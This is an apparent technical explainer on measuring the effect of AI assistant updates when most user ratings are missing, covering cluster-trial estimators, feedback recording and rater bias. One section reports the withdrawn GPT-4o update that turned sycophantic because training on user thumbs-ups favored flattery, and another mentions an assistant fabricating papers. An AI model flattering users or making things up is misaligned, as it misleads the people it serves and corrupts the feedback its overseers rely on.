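A software company can meet the requirement for complete covariates more easily than most medical trials can, since it usually has usage records for everybody. The requirement that the covariates predate the switch causes more trouble. Suppose the update is slow for some users, who become annoyed and open the app less, so they seldom see its question. Slowness then affects both satisfaction and responding, but no baseline covariate records it. *Two-Stage TMLE to reduce bias and improve efficiency in cluster randomized trials* proposes an estimator that can also adjust for causes of missing outcomes that arise after treatment begins.

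The assumption about workspace size affects which average the analyst estimates. With an exchangeable structure and a correlation of $\rho$, the equation divides each user's contribution by $1+(n_i-1)\rho$, where $n_i$ is the size of the workspace. If $\rho$ is 0.05, a user in a workspace of 10 counts 35 times as much as a user in a workspace of 1,000. In the earlier case of nine small workspaces and one large one, the exchangeable estimate would be about 7.6 points, while the average over workspaces is 9 points and the average over users is 0.8 points.

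Wang and colleagues simulated this kind of problem, with clusters of 10 to 90 people and a treatment that helped more in larger clusters. They report that the estimator of Prague and colleagues was too high by about 1.1, even with a correct missingness model. They measured this error against the average effect over clusters, but they used the independence structure, which gives every person equal weight and so estimates the average over people. Their simulation design implies an average effect of 5 over clusters and 6.09 over people, and this difference accounts for the error. A company that wants the effect on its average user should therefore choose independence and need not regard the reported error as a fault.

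### When the analyst can leave out colleagues' covariates

Prague and colleagues illustrate covariate interference with a Kenyan study in which people's risk of HIV infection was associated with their partner's age.

They found that the analyst can omit colleagues' covariates if these affect satisfaction or responding, but not both. The reason is that ratings are then missing at random given the user's own covariates alone. For one user, let $X$ be their own covariates and $Z$ their colleagues'. Given $X$, $Z$ and the arm $A$, satisfaction $Y$ does not affect the chance of a response. Without knowing $Z$, the chance of a response is an average over the possible values of $Z$:

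$$P(R=1\mid Y,X,A)=\sum_z P(R=1\mid X,Z=z,A)\,P(Z=z\mid Y,X,A).$$

If colleagues affect only satisfaction, $P(R=1\mid X,Z=z,A)$ is the same for every $z$, so the sum equals $P(R=1\mid X,A)$, which does not depend on $Y$. If they affect only whether the user responds, the user's satisfaction provides no further information about their colleagues. Then $P(Z=z\mid Y,X,A)$ equals $P(Z=z\mid X,A)$, and the sum is again $P(R=1\mid X,A)$.

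If colleagues affect both a user's satisfaction, $Y$, and whether the user answers, then satisfaction predicts answering even though it does not cause it. For example, skilled colleagues may make a user both more satisfied and more likely to answer. The analyst can prevent the resulting bias by including the colleagues' covariates, in the right form, in either the outcome model or the response model.

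An estimator that leaves out colleagues' covariates still needs a correct model of either the response probability or average satisfaction, given the user's own covariates. Leaving them out can make one of these models harder to get right. Suppose the response probability follows a logistic curve in a user's own past usage and that of their colleagues. Averaging over colleagues' usage generally produces a curve in the user's own usage that is not logistic, so an ordinary logistic regression would be slightly wrong. Satisfaction does not depend on colleagues in this example, so the outcome model keeps its original form and is the safer one to rely on.

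A regression that includes colleagues' covariates cannot have one term for each colleague, because workspaces differ in size. Prague et al. suggest summaries such as the average or maximum within the cluster, and acknowledge that the correct model is unlikely to be known. The choice of summary can matter a good deal. If a workspace needs only one expert to write good instructions for everybody, then the presence of an expert predicts satisfaction, and average expertise may be a poor substitute.

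### An update with no effect

Suppose colleagues affect both whether users are satisfied and whether they respond. Half the workspaces are skilled, meaning that an experienced colleague filled them with good instructions before the experiment. The other users all have the same job and past usage, so their own covariates are identical. In skilled workspaces, 80% of these users are satisfied, compared with 50% elsewhere. The update changes who answers but not who is satisfied, so the true average is 65% in both arms.

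| Arm | Workspaces | Users | Response probability | Answers | Favorable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | skilled | 1,000 | 0.08 | 80 | 64 |
| Old model | other | 1,000 | 0.02 | 20 | 10 |
| Update | skilled | 1,000 | 0.05 | 50 | 40 |
| Update | other | 1,000 | 0.05 | 50 | 25 |

An analyst who omits skill from both models will predict the respondents' average for everyone and assign everyone a response probability of 0.05. The AIPW estimate is then 0.74 for the old model and 0.65 for the update, a false effect of −0.09 that might lead the company to withdraw a harmless update. The response rates would not reveal the error, since exactly 5% of users answer in each arm.

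Skill does not affect who answers in the update arm, so the analyst can omit it there and still get the correct estimate of 0.65. In the other arm, including skill in either model is enough to lower the estimate from 0.74 to 0.65.

The false effect would also disappear if the response pattern were the same in both arms. With probabilities of 0.08 and 0.02 under both versions, the analyst would estimate 0.74 for each, and the biases would cancel.

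Hossain, Diaz-Ordaz and Bartlett (2016), in *Missing continuous outcomes under covariate dependent missingness in cluster randomised trials*, derived the general condition for a plain comparison of respondents. Let $b_a$ be the change in the outcome per unit of a covariate in arm $a$, $\bar x_a$ the covariate's average among respondents in that arm, and $\bar x$ its average among everyone. In this notation,

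$$\text{bias}=b_1(\bar x_1-\bar x)-b_0(\bar x_0-\bar x).$$

They derived this for averages of cluster means, but it also holds for averages over people. In the example, skilled workspaces contain half of all users, 80% of the respondents on the old model, and 50% of those on the update. The bias is 0.3 × 0 − 0.3 × 0.3 = −0.09.

The formula also shows that bias can remain even when both arms have the same response pattern. Suppose the patterns are the same, but the update raises satisfaction in skilled workspaces from 80% to 90% and has no effect elsewhere. The true average effect is 5 points. The slope $b_1$ is now 0.4, so the bias is 0.4 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.03, and the analyst reports 8 points. The bias is sure to cancel only if the response pattern is the same in both arms and the effect of the update does not vary with the omitted covariate.

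### Simulations and the number of clusters

Prague and colleagues tested the estimator on simulated trials with a true effect of 2.0. The treatment effect varied with each person's own covariate, and the cluster average of that covariate affected both the outcome and its chance of being missing. About 26% of outcomes were missing. A correct model included the cluster average, and a wrong model used an unrelated covariate. The table gives results over 1,000 simulated datasets with the independence structure. Coverage is the share of 95% confidence intervals that contained the true effect, so it should be close to 95%.

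| Method | Bias, 100 clusters | Coverage | Bias, 10 clusters | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of respondents | −1.73 | 0% | −1.72 | 13% |
| Weighting alone, correct model | −0.01 | 94% | −0.16 | 84% |
| Doubly robust, only missingness model correct | −0.01 | 99% | −0.01 | 92% |
| Doubly robust, only outcome model correct | 0.00 | 95% | 0.00 | 86% |
| Doubly robust, both correct | 0.00 | 96% | 0.00 | 87% |

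The comparison of respondents missed most of the effect, and adding clusters narrowed its confidence intervals without removing the bias. The doubly robust estimator had almost no bias when at least one of its two models was correct, as the theory predicts.

The estimates were much more precise, however, when the outcome model was the correct one. With 100 clusters, their standard deviation was 0.03 when only the outcome model was correct and 0.31 when only the missingness model was. With 10 clusters and only the missingness model correct, it was 2.7, which is larger than the effect itself. A company that runs one experiment would learn little from an estimate with that much spread, even though the estimator is unbiased.

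The confidence intervals were too narrow with 10 clusters. The usual standard error for this estimator treats each cluster as a single observation, and ten observations are too few to measure variation well. The problem was worse when people in the same cluster had similar outcomes. In a simulation with a within-cluster correlation of about 0.2, the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.43, but the average reported standard error was 0.25, and coverage was 77%. A standard small-sample correction raised coverage only to 80%. With 100 clusters, coverage was about 95%.

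A company that randomizes a dozen large customers will have this problem even if those customers have a million users among them, while a company with thousands of workspaces usually will not.

### The South African trial

Prague and colleagues applied the method to a trial of 1,181 South African men in 22 clusters. Half of the clusters received a program to reduce the risk of HIV and other sexually transmitted infections, and the rest received general health education. The outcome, measured a year later, was the percentage of acts of intercourse that were protected. It was missing for 20.8% of men in the HIV program and 17.5% in the control group.

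| Method | Effect, percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of respondents | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| Weighting alone | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| Covariate adjustment alone | 5.4 | 1.7 |
| Doubly robust | 7.3 | 2.9 |

The doubly robust estimate is nearly twice the unadjusted one, and its 95% confidence interval, from 1.6 to 13.0, excludes zero. Prague and colleagues think the missing data probably biased the unadjusted estimate. They may be right, but the true effect is unknown, and the weighted estimate gives some reason for doubt. Weighting alone would also be consistent if the missingness model were correct, yet it gave 3.4. Chance differences among the 22 clusters or a faulty model could explain why it differs from the doubly robust estimate. The analysts chose the covariates for both models by an automatic stepwise search, which Prague, Wang and De Gruttola warn can overfit.

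A doubly robust estimate can also differ from a plain comparison for reasons other than missing data. Prague, Wang and De Gruttola reanalyzed a trial of latrine marketing in 100 communities in rural Bangladesh, where only 3.5% of outcomes were missing. The estimated odds ratio for owning a hygienic latrine rose from 1.21 in the plain comparison to 1.55 with the doubly robust estimator. They attributed the increase mainly to the outcome models, which adjust for covariate differences between the arms, because all the weights were close to 1.

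The South African analysis also relied on the result about omitted covariates. Prague and colleagues tested whether the cluster average of each covariate predicted the outcome and whether it predicted missingness. None was significantly associated with both, so they left out all the cluster averages. For example, the average score for peer norms about condoms predicted missingness (p < 0.001) but not the outcome (p = 0.23). With 22 clusters, a test can easily miss a real association between a cluster average and the outcome, so a p-value of 0.23 is weak evidence that peer norms had no effect.

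### A simulation that ignored interference

Prague and colleagues also checked what would happen if they were wrong to omit the cluster averages. They simulated a trial resembling the South African one, with a true effect of 5.73, in which each cluster's average age and average condom knowledge affected both the outcome and whether it was missing. They left every cluster average out of both models. With 50 clusters, the doubly robust estimate had a bias of 0.04, and 95% of its confidence intervals contained the true effect. They concluded that the small bias justified using the method on the trial despite ignoring interference.

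This simulation was a mild test because it drew each person's covariates independently of everyone else's in the cluster, so cluster averages varied little. The standard deviation was 7 years for individual ages but only 1.3 years for the average age in a cluster of 30. A cluster one standard deviation older than usual had about 3% higher odds of a missing outcome, and its outcomes were 0.6 points lower. For average condom knowledge, the corresponding figures were 4% and 1.3 points. With about a fifth of outcomes missing, these effects together would bias the average in an arm by roughly 0.01 points, so almost any estimator would do well here without accounting for interference.

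Real clusters are often much less mixed. Everyone at a software company may be good with computers, and hardly anyone at the firm next door. In the workspace example, suppose that satisfaction and response probability both rise linearly with the share of skilled people in a workspace, from their values in an unskilled workspace to their values in a skilled one. The bias is then proportional to the variance of that share across workspaces. The table gives the false effect for workspaces of 30 people when half of all people are skilled.

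| How skilled people are distributed | False effect |
|---|---|
| At random across workspaces | −0.3 points |
| Correlation of 0.3 between colleagues' skill | −2.9 points |
| Everyone in a workspace skilled, or no one | −9 points |

A company has baseline covariates for all its users, so it can check without any ratings whether the workspace averages of those covariates vary more than they would if users were assigned to workspaces at random. If they vary much more, the simulation gives little reassurance about leaving the averages out.

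### Later estimators for cluster trials

Later work relaxes several of the assumptions. Wang and colleagues allow baseline covariates to be missing. The analyst can replace each missing value with a constant and add an indicator that it was missing, so "job role unknown" becomes its own category. Values may be missing for any reason, as long as this does not depend on which arm the workspace is in. Whether a user answers must still be unrelated to satisfaction, given the recorded values and which values are missing.

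Wang and colleagues applied their estimator to a trial that resembles the workspace experiment. In the trial, 56 work groups at one company either received a program to reduce conflict between work and family life or did not. Employees rated their control over their working hours from 1 to 5, and 20% of the ratings were missing. The comparison of respondents estimated the effect at 0.17, the estimator of Prague and colleagues at 0.22, and the new estimator at 0.20. Wang and colleagues suggest that the estimates may be similar because the ratings were missing completely at random. They also propose a sensitivity analysis for ratings that are missing not at random.

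The estimator in *Multiply robust generalized estimating equations for cluster randomized trials with missing outcomes* accepts several missingness models and several outcome models, and is consistent if any one of them is correct. This is useful when the analyst has the right covariates but is unsure how to combine them. It does not help when a needed covariate is missing from the data. In the workspace example, every model the analyst supplied would be wrong if the data had no record of skill.

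Sometimes a whole cluster is missing, for example because a customer's administrator has turned the survey off. Chang and Wang (2023), in *Estimating Marginal Treatment Effect in Cluster Randomized Trials with Multi-level Missing Outcomes*, cite two reviews in which 18% and 31% of cluster trials had lost entire clusters. They model the probability that a cluster stays in the study separately from the probability that a person in a remaining cluster responds, and weight each respondent by the inverse of the product. If a workspace keeps the survey on with probability 0.8 and its users answer with probability 0.05, each respondent has a weight of 1/(0.8 × 0.05) = 25. The analyst can supply several models for each probability, and at least one model for each must be correct. The method uses only weights, so it has no outcome model to protect the estimate if all the models for either probability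 are wrong. Chang and Wang also assume that whether a person responds does not depend on the individual covariates of others in the cluster, a dependence that Prague and colleagues had allowed.

Researchers have also extended double robustness to other outcomes. *Estimands and doubly robust estimation for cluster-randomized trials with survival outcomes* (2025) covers the time until an event, such as a user abandoning a company's product. The bias was larger when both models were wrong, particularly at later times. *Doubly robust estimation of while-alive estimands in individually-randomized and cluster-randomized trials* (2026) covers events that can recur before a final one such as death. In simulations with 50 clusters whose size affected the outcomes, its estimator was off by at most 1.7% when either side of the modeling was correct.

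The two-stage method mentioned earlier handles shared covariates differently. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the analyst first corrects for missing outcomes within each cluster, then compares the clusters. Skill is the same for everyone in a workspace, so it cannot distort that workspace's average. In the workspace example, the analyst would estimate 0.8 for each skilled workspace and 0.5 for each of the others. The average over equally large workspaces would then be 0.65 in both arms, even if nobody had recorded skill.

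The method needs large clusters, and Wang and colleagues note that its theory requires cluster sizes to grow faster than the number of clusters. With 10 users per workspace, about 82% of the unskilled workspaces on the old model will return no answers, compared with 43% of the skilled ones. Averaging over the workspaces with at least one answer would give about 0.73 for the old model and 0.65 for the update, so most of the false effect would remain.

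## How user feedback is recorded and why most of it is missing

The estimators for cluster trials assume that satisfaction does not affect who answers, given the treatment arm and the recorded covariates. Whether this is plausible for an AI assistant depends on what happens between a response appearing on the screen and a rating reaching the company's database.

### From a response to a stored rating

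Suppose a user asks the assistant to summarize a contract. Before the company has a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for the summary, the user must read it, form a judgment, notice the buttons and decide to press one, and the system must store the result. The probability of a rating is the product of the probabilities of these steps, each given that the earlier ones happened:

$$P(R=1)=P(\text{read})\times P(\text{judge})\times P(\text{notice})\times P(\text{press})\times P(\text{store}).$$

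If the five steps have probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.02 and 1, for example, about 0.6% of responses receive a rating. If dissatisfied users press a button with probability 0.04 and satisfied users with probability 0.02, and the other steps are the same for everyone, dissatisfied users are twice as likely to appear in the data. Ratings are missing not at random if satisfaction affects even one of the five steps.

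Many users read only part of a response. In *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people about their use of AI assistants. Some said they skimmed the output or, when short of time, pasted it into their work unchecked. The model's style also affects how much people read, since a long block of unformatted text is hard to read on a phone. Someone who never read a response has no opinion of it, so their rating is nonexistent rather than missing. The workspace experiment avoids this problem by asking users about the assistant as a whole.

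How easily a user can judge a response depends on the topic. A programmer can run the code, but a user who asks for scholarly papers has to look each one up. One interview participant said that the assistant makes up one or two papers out of five. A user who doesn't check may be satisfied with a list that includes made-up papers.

Some users don't know that they can give feedback. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. Among the 78 who had not used the feedback features, the most common reason was not knowing that the features existed (34.6%). Whether a user knows about them probably depends mostly on experience with the product, which a company can record.

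People who have stopped using the app also never see a question asked inside it. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that a thumbs-down share 10 percentage points higher on a user's first day with Meta's chatbot was associated with 7% lower odds of still being active in the second week. They controlled for several measures of first-day use, but the association may not be causal. If dissatisfied users leave, a question that appears after a month will reach too few of them.

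Satisfaction and personality probably matter most when a user decides whether to press a feedback button. A dissatisfied user has many alternatives to rating. Eight of the 16 people whom Sharma, Zhang and colleagues interviewed said that they rephrased or repeated the request. Others started a new chat, switched to another model or fixed the output by hand, and one usually yelled at the assistant three or four times first. A satisfied user can carry on working without rating. Patience, which no company records, may affect both how satisfied people are and whether they rate.

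Finally, the system has to store the rating with the right context. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed feedback on Anthropic's assistant Claude, where a rating applies to a whole conversation rather than one response. Anthropic also keeps this feedback data longer than ordinary conversations. An analyst who later wants to use conversation topic as a covariate may therefore have it only for raters, but the AIPW estimator needs covariates for everyone. Cooper and Zafiroglu note that ChatGPT users could not change their feedback after submitting it, so someone who later discovered that an answer was false could not take back a thumbs-up.

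### What silence means for each signal

Companies record many signals besides thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A response with no rating counts as a zero if the company is measuring whether the user pressed thumbs-up, but as a missing value if it is measuring whether the user was satisfied, because it learns that only when the user says so.

| Signal | If the user does nothing | What the company still doesn't know |
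|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | missing value | whether the user was pleased, annoyed or indifferent |
| Emoji reaction | missing value, which Meta codes as zero | the same |
| Side-by-side choice | missing value | which response the user would have preferred |
| Written complaint | missing value for satisfaction, zero for the number of complaints | whether the user had a complaint and kept it to themselves |
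| Copying the response | recorded zero | whether the user needed a copy |
| Regenerating the response | recorded zero | whether the user accepted the answer or gave up |
| Continued use | recorded zero once the time limit passes | whether the user left because the task was done |

An advantage of side-by-side choices is that the company chooses whom to ask. If it chooses at random, it knows the probability that a user is asked and has to model only whether users who see the question answer it.

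Han and colleagues train a model to predict "Love Reactions", which users give by pressing and holding a message and choosing a heart. Only about 0.1% of responses get a heart, and they label all the others zero. These labels are correct if the outcome is the reaction itself. An experiment on the reaction rate then has no missing outcomes, and randomization is enough to estimate an update's effect on that rate. But an update could raise the rate by making satisfied users more likely to give hearts, without making anyone more satisfied.

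Behavioral signals such as continued use are nearly complete but ambiguous. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed the models behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. It treats another message within 10 minutes as a sign that the user found the response engaging, which is reasonable for a companion but much less so for a coding assistant. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied a coding assistant at Google and found that conversations with negative sentiment lasted about 10 turns, compared with 6 for positive conversations and 4 for neutral ones, because developers kept writing while the problem remained.

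Nam and colleagues used a language model to score the sentiment of each of these follow-up messages as a judgment of the response before it. The model could score about 83% of user turns, but only 8% expressed any sentiment, nearly all of it negative. Neutral messages received a score of zero, which is a recorded value. A third of conversations consisted of a single request, so they had no score. Those users may have got what they needed or given up.

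Coding silence as zero also changes which users a metric covers. Meta measures "engagement breadth" by counting users who don't engage as zeros, but it averages "engagement depth" only over users who engage at all. Suppose 50 of 100 users send 10 messages each. After an update, those 50 still send 10 each, and 10 of the others start sending 2 each. The average depth falls from 10 messages to 8.7, even though no user has become less active, because the update has changed who is in the average, as can happen in a comparison of survey respondents.

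### How many users respond

Nam and colleagues sampled 372 developers who held about 6,300 conversations with Google's assistant over nine weeks in 2025. The developers rated about 0.6% of turns, and about 2% of conversations contained a rating. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) cites an estimate that 1–3% of users give feedback such as a thumbs up or down. According to the WildFeedback dataset, cited by Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, users expressed feedback in their messages in about 4% of a million ChatGPT conversations.

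Users answer questions at the end of a conversation a little more often. *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (2026) covers 8,880 customer support conversations at a consumer-goods company, some with an automated assistant and some by phone. Customers rated 537 of them, or 6%.

Rates can be far higher when people have agreed to give feedback. In a trial deployment of an AI agent for analyzing genomes, participants submitted 96 pieces of feedback over 111 conversations, a rate of 86.5%, according to *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026). A company could recruit a panel of users on similar terms, but the panel might not resemble other users. Constantly asking all users for feedback could change the outcome being measured, since *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* notes that earlier research suggests frequent requests can make users less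 satisfied.

These percentages have different denominators, and the choice of denominator matters when estimating the effect of an update. The average satisfaction in $\tau$ weights all users equally, but an average over thumbs gives more weight to users who rate more often. If one user leaves 30 thumbs-ups and ten others leave one thumbs-down each, 75% of the ratings are favorable, but only 9% of the raters are satisfied. The company needs to combine each user's ratings into one outcome before it fits any model.

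### How raters differ from non-raters

Raters tend to be heavier users. Cooper and Zafiroglu found that daily ChatGPT users were more likely to rate responses with a thumbs up or down, although the association was weak. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that 81.4% of people who finished a long survey about AI assistants used them daily, compared with 28.7% of those who completed only part of it.

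A company can adjust for usage because it has usage data for everyone, but it is harder to find out whether satisfaction still differs after that adjustment. In the same survey, average satisfaction with ChatGPT was 3.83 among those who finished and 3.50 among those who didn't, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.30). But only 20 of the people who stopped early had rated ChatGPT, so the survey could easily have missed a real difference. Even those 20 had answered part of the survey, and people who ignored it might differ more.

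Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, sampled about 100,000 conversations at random from Microsoft's chatbot Bing Copilot, and another 100,000 from those that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They did most of their analysis on the random sample because selection bias in the ratings may be strong. They also had a language model judge whether the chatbot had completed each user's task, which gave them a measure even for conversations without a rating. Across work activities, the completion rate and the share of ratings that were positive had a correlation above 0.75.

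This suggests that thumbs can show which tasks a chatbot does well, but it is much weaker evidence that they can measure the effect of an update. The correlation would be the same even if raters were 20 points less favorable than other users in every activity. But if that gap were 20 points under one model version and 10 under another, the measured difference between the versions would be wrong. The completion judgments are also rough. Tomlinson and colleagues cite a separate check that scored agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The classifier's agreement with people was 0.29 in one comparison and 0.12 in another, while people's agreement with one another was only 0.25.

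Language models could also estimate the satisfaction of users who leave no rating from their conversations. *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* reports a correlation of about 0.65 between such estimates and customers' own ratings. But this correlation can be measured only for customers who gave a rating. If the other customers hide their annoyance better than those who gave ratings, the estimates for them could be too high.

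The mix of raters can also change as the model improves. Sharma, McCain and colleagues found that potentially harmful conversations became more common in Claude's feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025. They could not tell whether behavior had changed or different users had begun to leave feedback. They raise the possibility that better models make fewer basic mistakes, so fewer people leave feedback about those mistakes and other kinds of conversation make up more of the data. In an experiment, the same process would make the people who rate the updated model differ from those who rate the old one.

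### Biases in Meta's user signals

Nie and colleagues trained models to predict user signals from conversations. In a small study, they found several biases that made these predictions unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning. The same biases can mislead a company that counts reactions to compare two versions.

Users often reacted late. When a model asked for clarification, they tended to leave no thumbs-up on the question and then react to the concrete answer that followed. The question may have made the good answer possible, but the reaction was recorded only for the answer. An update that made the model ask more questions could therefore receive fewer thumbs-ups per response while improving the final answers.

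Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks, good wishes and flattery are common. Han and colleagues similarly found that messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. It is hard to tell whether users who react this way are rating the conversation or politely replying to a farewell.

The ratio of positive to negative feedback varied widely between tasks, for example between romantic role-play and image generation. If an update leads people to do more role-play, overall ratings can change even if the quality of responses within each task stays the same. Adjusting for the task doesn't fully solve this, because the update may affect which tasks users choose afterward. The analyst can safely adjust for each user's mix of tasks before the update.

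Earlier turns also affected the signals. The models Meta trained relied too heavily on the user's mood earlier in the conversation and too little on the quality of the last response. This is a serious problem for learning which response users liked. It matters less in the workspace experiment, where all of a user's conversations after the switch come from the same version and the company wants to know their combined effect.

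### Missing ratings and invalid ratings

Some of these biases would remain even if every user rated every response. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is the best-known example of a harmful change that received favorable ratings.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One of them used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as an extra reward signal in training. OpenAI had reason to think this would help, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Its early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery). OpenAI thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy, because it can favor agreeable answers.

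Like the A/B tests, OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, but no evaluation before the launch specifically tracked sycophancy. The company began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. By Sunday, the model's behavior was clearly unacceptable. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

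OpenAI's explanation is that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to show sycophancy in enough detail. That explanation concerns what the tests measured, not who responded. The two kinds of error are easier to tell apart with a second outcome. Let $Y$ be 1 if a user is satisfied, as before, and let $B$ be 1 if the assistant actually benefited them. In each arm,

$$E[Y\mid R=1]-E[B]=\big(E[Y\mid R=1]-E[Y]\big)+\big(E[Y]-E[B]\big).$$

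The first difference on the right is the error from missing ratings, because respondents are not typical of all users. The other is the error from invalid ratings, because satisfaction is not the same as benefit. Suppose an update makes the assistant more flattering:

| Measure | Old model | Update | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied, among respondents | 60% | 75% | +15 points |
| Satisfied, among all users | 60% | 70% | +10 points |
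| Benefited, among all users | 60% | 55% | −5 points |

If its assumptions hold, the AIPW estimator lowers the estimated gain from 15 points to 10. It can't correct the remaining 15-point gap between satisfaction and benefit, because it has no data on benefit. Correcting for missing ratings can also move the estimate farther from the benefit. If flattered users had seldom responded, the respondents might have shown a gain of only 2 points, and the correction would have raised the estimate to the same 10.

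Some evidence suggests that satisfaction and benefit diverge in this way. Sharma, McCain and colleagues used a language model to find Claude conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Users who rated these conversations gave them a larger share of thumbs-ups than average. The share was also above average where users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, but below average where they had acted on the assistant's advice or adopted its value judgments. Users in the latter cases often expressed regret. People could report harm they recognized, but had no reason to complain about a false belief they still held. These figures come only from people who left ratings, so selection may explain part of the pattern.

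*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) measured satisfaction in an experiment, so its results are less likely to be explained by which users chose to give ratings. Participants were most satisfied with genuine answers, less satisfied with fabricated ones, and least satisfied when the assistant declined to answer. An update that replaced fabrications with honest refusals could lower satisfaction even if every user gave a rating.

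After the rollback, OpenAI said that it would add tests for sycophancy and would let concerns about a model's behavior block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. Both measures address the validity of the ratings. OpenAI also planned an optional "alpha" phase in which interested users could try some models before launch and give direct feedback. Their comments may reveal problems that thumbs-up ratings don't show, but these volunteers are another self-selected group.

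## What goes wrong when satisfaction affects who responds

If satisfaction is exactly what the company wants to measure, missing ratings are the only problem, and the AIPW estimator can work well when they are missing at random. In the simulation where Yildiz and colleagues found a false effect of 7 points among respondents, a doubly robust estimator with the right covariates was off by only about 0.2 points on average. But they had designed the simulation so that satisfaction and responding were unrelated among users with the same covariates. If dissatisfied users respond more often for reasons the covariates don't capture, the estimate can be badly wrong even when both models fit the data perfectly.

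### The gap between raters and everyone else

Consider users in one arm who have the same covariates $X$. The ratings show $E[Y\mid X,R=1]$, the average among those who respond, and the company wants $E[Y\mid X]$. Since $R$ is either 0 or 1,

$$E[YR\mid X]=E[Y\mid X,R=1]\,P(R=1\mid X).$$

The covariance between satisfaction and responding is, by definition, $E[YR\mid X]-E[Y\mid X]\,P(R=1\mid X)$. Substituting the equation above and dividing by the response probability gives

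$$E[Y\mid X,R=1]-E[Y\mid X]=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(Y,R\mid X)}{P(R=1\mid X)}.$$

The gap is zero if ratings are missing at random, and negative if dissatisfied users respond more often. The response probability is in the denominator, so a small covariance can produce a large gap when few people respond. If a share $q$ of these users are satisfied, and satisfied users respond with probability $r_1$ and dissatisfied users with probability $r_0$, the covariance is $q(1-q)(r_1-r_0)$.

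The AIPW estimator does not remove this gap. The analyst fits the outcome model to respondents, so even a perfect fit gives $E[Y\mid X,R=1]$. A perfect missingness model gives $P(R=1\mid X)$, which averages over satisfied and dissatisfied users. If either model fits perfectly, the estimate approaches the average of $E[Y\mid X,R=1]$ over all users, and its bias is the average of the gap. Double robustness protects against one wrong model, but not against a false assumption about why ratings are missing.

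### An update that seems to help but does harm

Suppose each arm has 10,000 users with identical recorded covariates. The update makes satisfied users twice as likely to respond and makes some users dissatisfied.

| | Old model | Update |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 8,000 | 7,500 |
| Dissatisfied users | 2,000 | 2,500 |
| Response rate if satisfied | 1% | 2% |
| Response rate if dissatisfied | 4% | 4% |
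| Favorable ratings | 80 | 150 |
| Unfavorable ratings | 80 | 100 |
| Satisfaction among raters | 50% | 60% |
| Satisfaction among all users | 80% | 75% |

The covariance formula gives a gap of −0.0048/0.016 = −30 points for the old model and −0.00375/0.025 = −15 points for the update. The ratings understate satisfaction in both arms, but by less in the arm with the update.

An analyst using AIPW would predict 0.5 for every user of the old model and 0.6 for every user of the update, and would estimate their response probabilities as 0.016 and 0.025. No other models would fit these data better. The analyst would therefore estimate a gain of 10 points when the true effect is a loss of 5.

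A better prediction would not help. Suppose the analyst predicted the true value, 0.8, for every user of the old model. The 80 favorable ratings would each have an error of +0.2 and the 80 unfavorable ones an error of −0.8, for a total of −48. Each respondent represents 62.5 users, so the total correction over 10,000 users would be −3,000, or −0.3 per user, which would lower the estimate from the correct 0.8 to 0.5.

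### Why more ratings and better models do not help

The 95% confidence interval for the estimated effect runs from about 0 to 20 points with 10,000 users per arm, and would run from about 9 to 11 points with a million. The larger experiment would make the company more confident that the update helped, even though the update is harmful.

Surveys of COVID-19 vaccination had this problem. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with official counts of people who had received a first dose. By May 2021, a survey that recruited through Facebook and received about 250,000 responses a week overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points. A panel with about 1,000 responses per wave was off by about 4 points. The Facebook survey's error had been only a few points in January, so its estimate of the change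 since then was wrong too. An update can distort a comparison between arms in the same way if it changes how strongly satisfaction affects who responds.

Bradley and colleagues write the error of a plain average of $n$ respondents from a population of $N$ as

$$\bar Y_n-\bar Y_N=\rho_{Y,R}\times\sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}}\times\sigma_Y,$$

where $\rho_{Y,R}$ is the correlation between the outcome and responding, and $\sigma_Y$ is the outcome's standard deviation. This is the covariance formula in another form, applied to the whole population. In the old model's arm, the correlation is only about −0.1, but the 160 ratings are roughly as accurate as a random sample of two users. By the same calculation, the Facebook survey in April 2021 was worth a random sample of fewer than 10 people.

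Much smaller correlations can also matter. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) puts the correlation between voting for Donald Trump and responding to a large 2024 election poll at about −0.003, after accounting for turnout. In an evenly divided population with a 1% response rate, that correlation would shift the result by about 1.5 points. Researchers could calculate the correlation because they had the election results. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) points out that data on respondents alone are not enough to calculate it. A company has no official count of satisfied users to compare its ratings with.

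More flexible models do not solve the problem either, because they only estimate $E[Y\mid X,R=1]$ more precisely. Testing a model on held-out ratings does not solve it, because those ratings also come from people who chose to respond. In the old model's arm, a prediction of 50% would match the held-out ratings, while the true figure of 80% would look 30 points too high.

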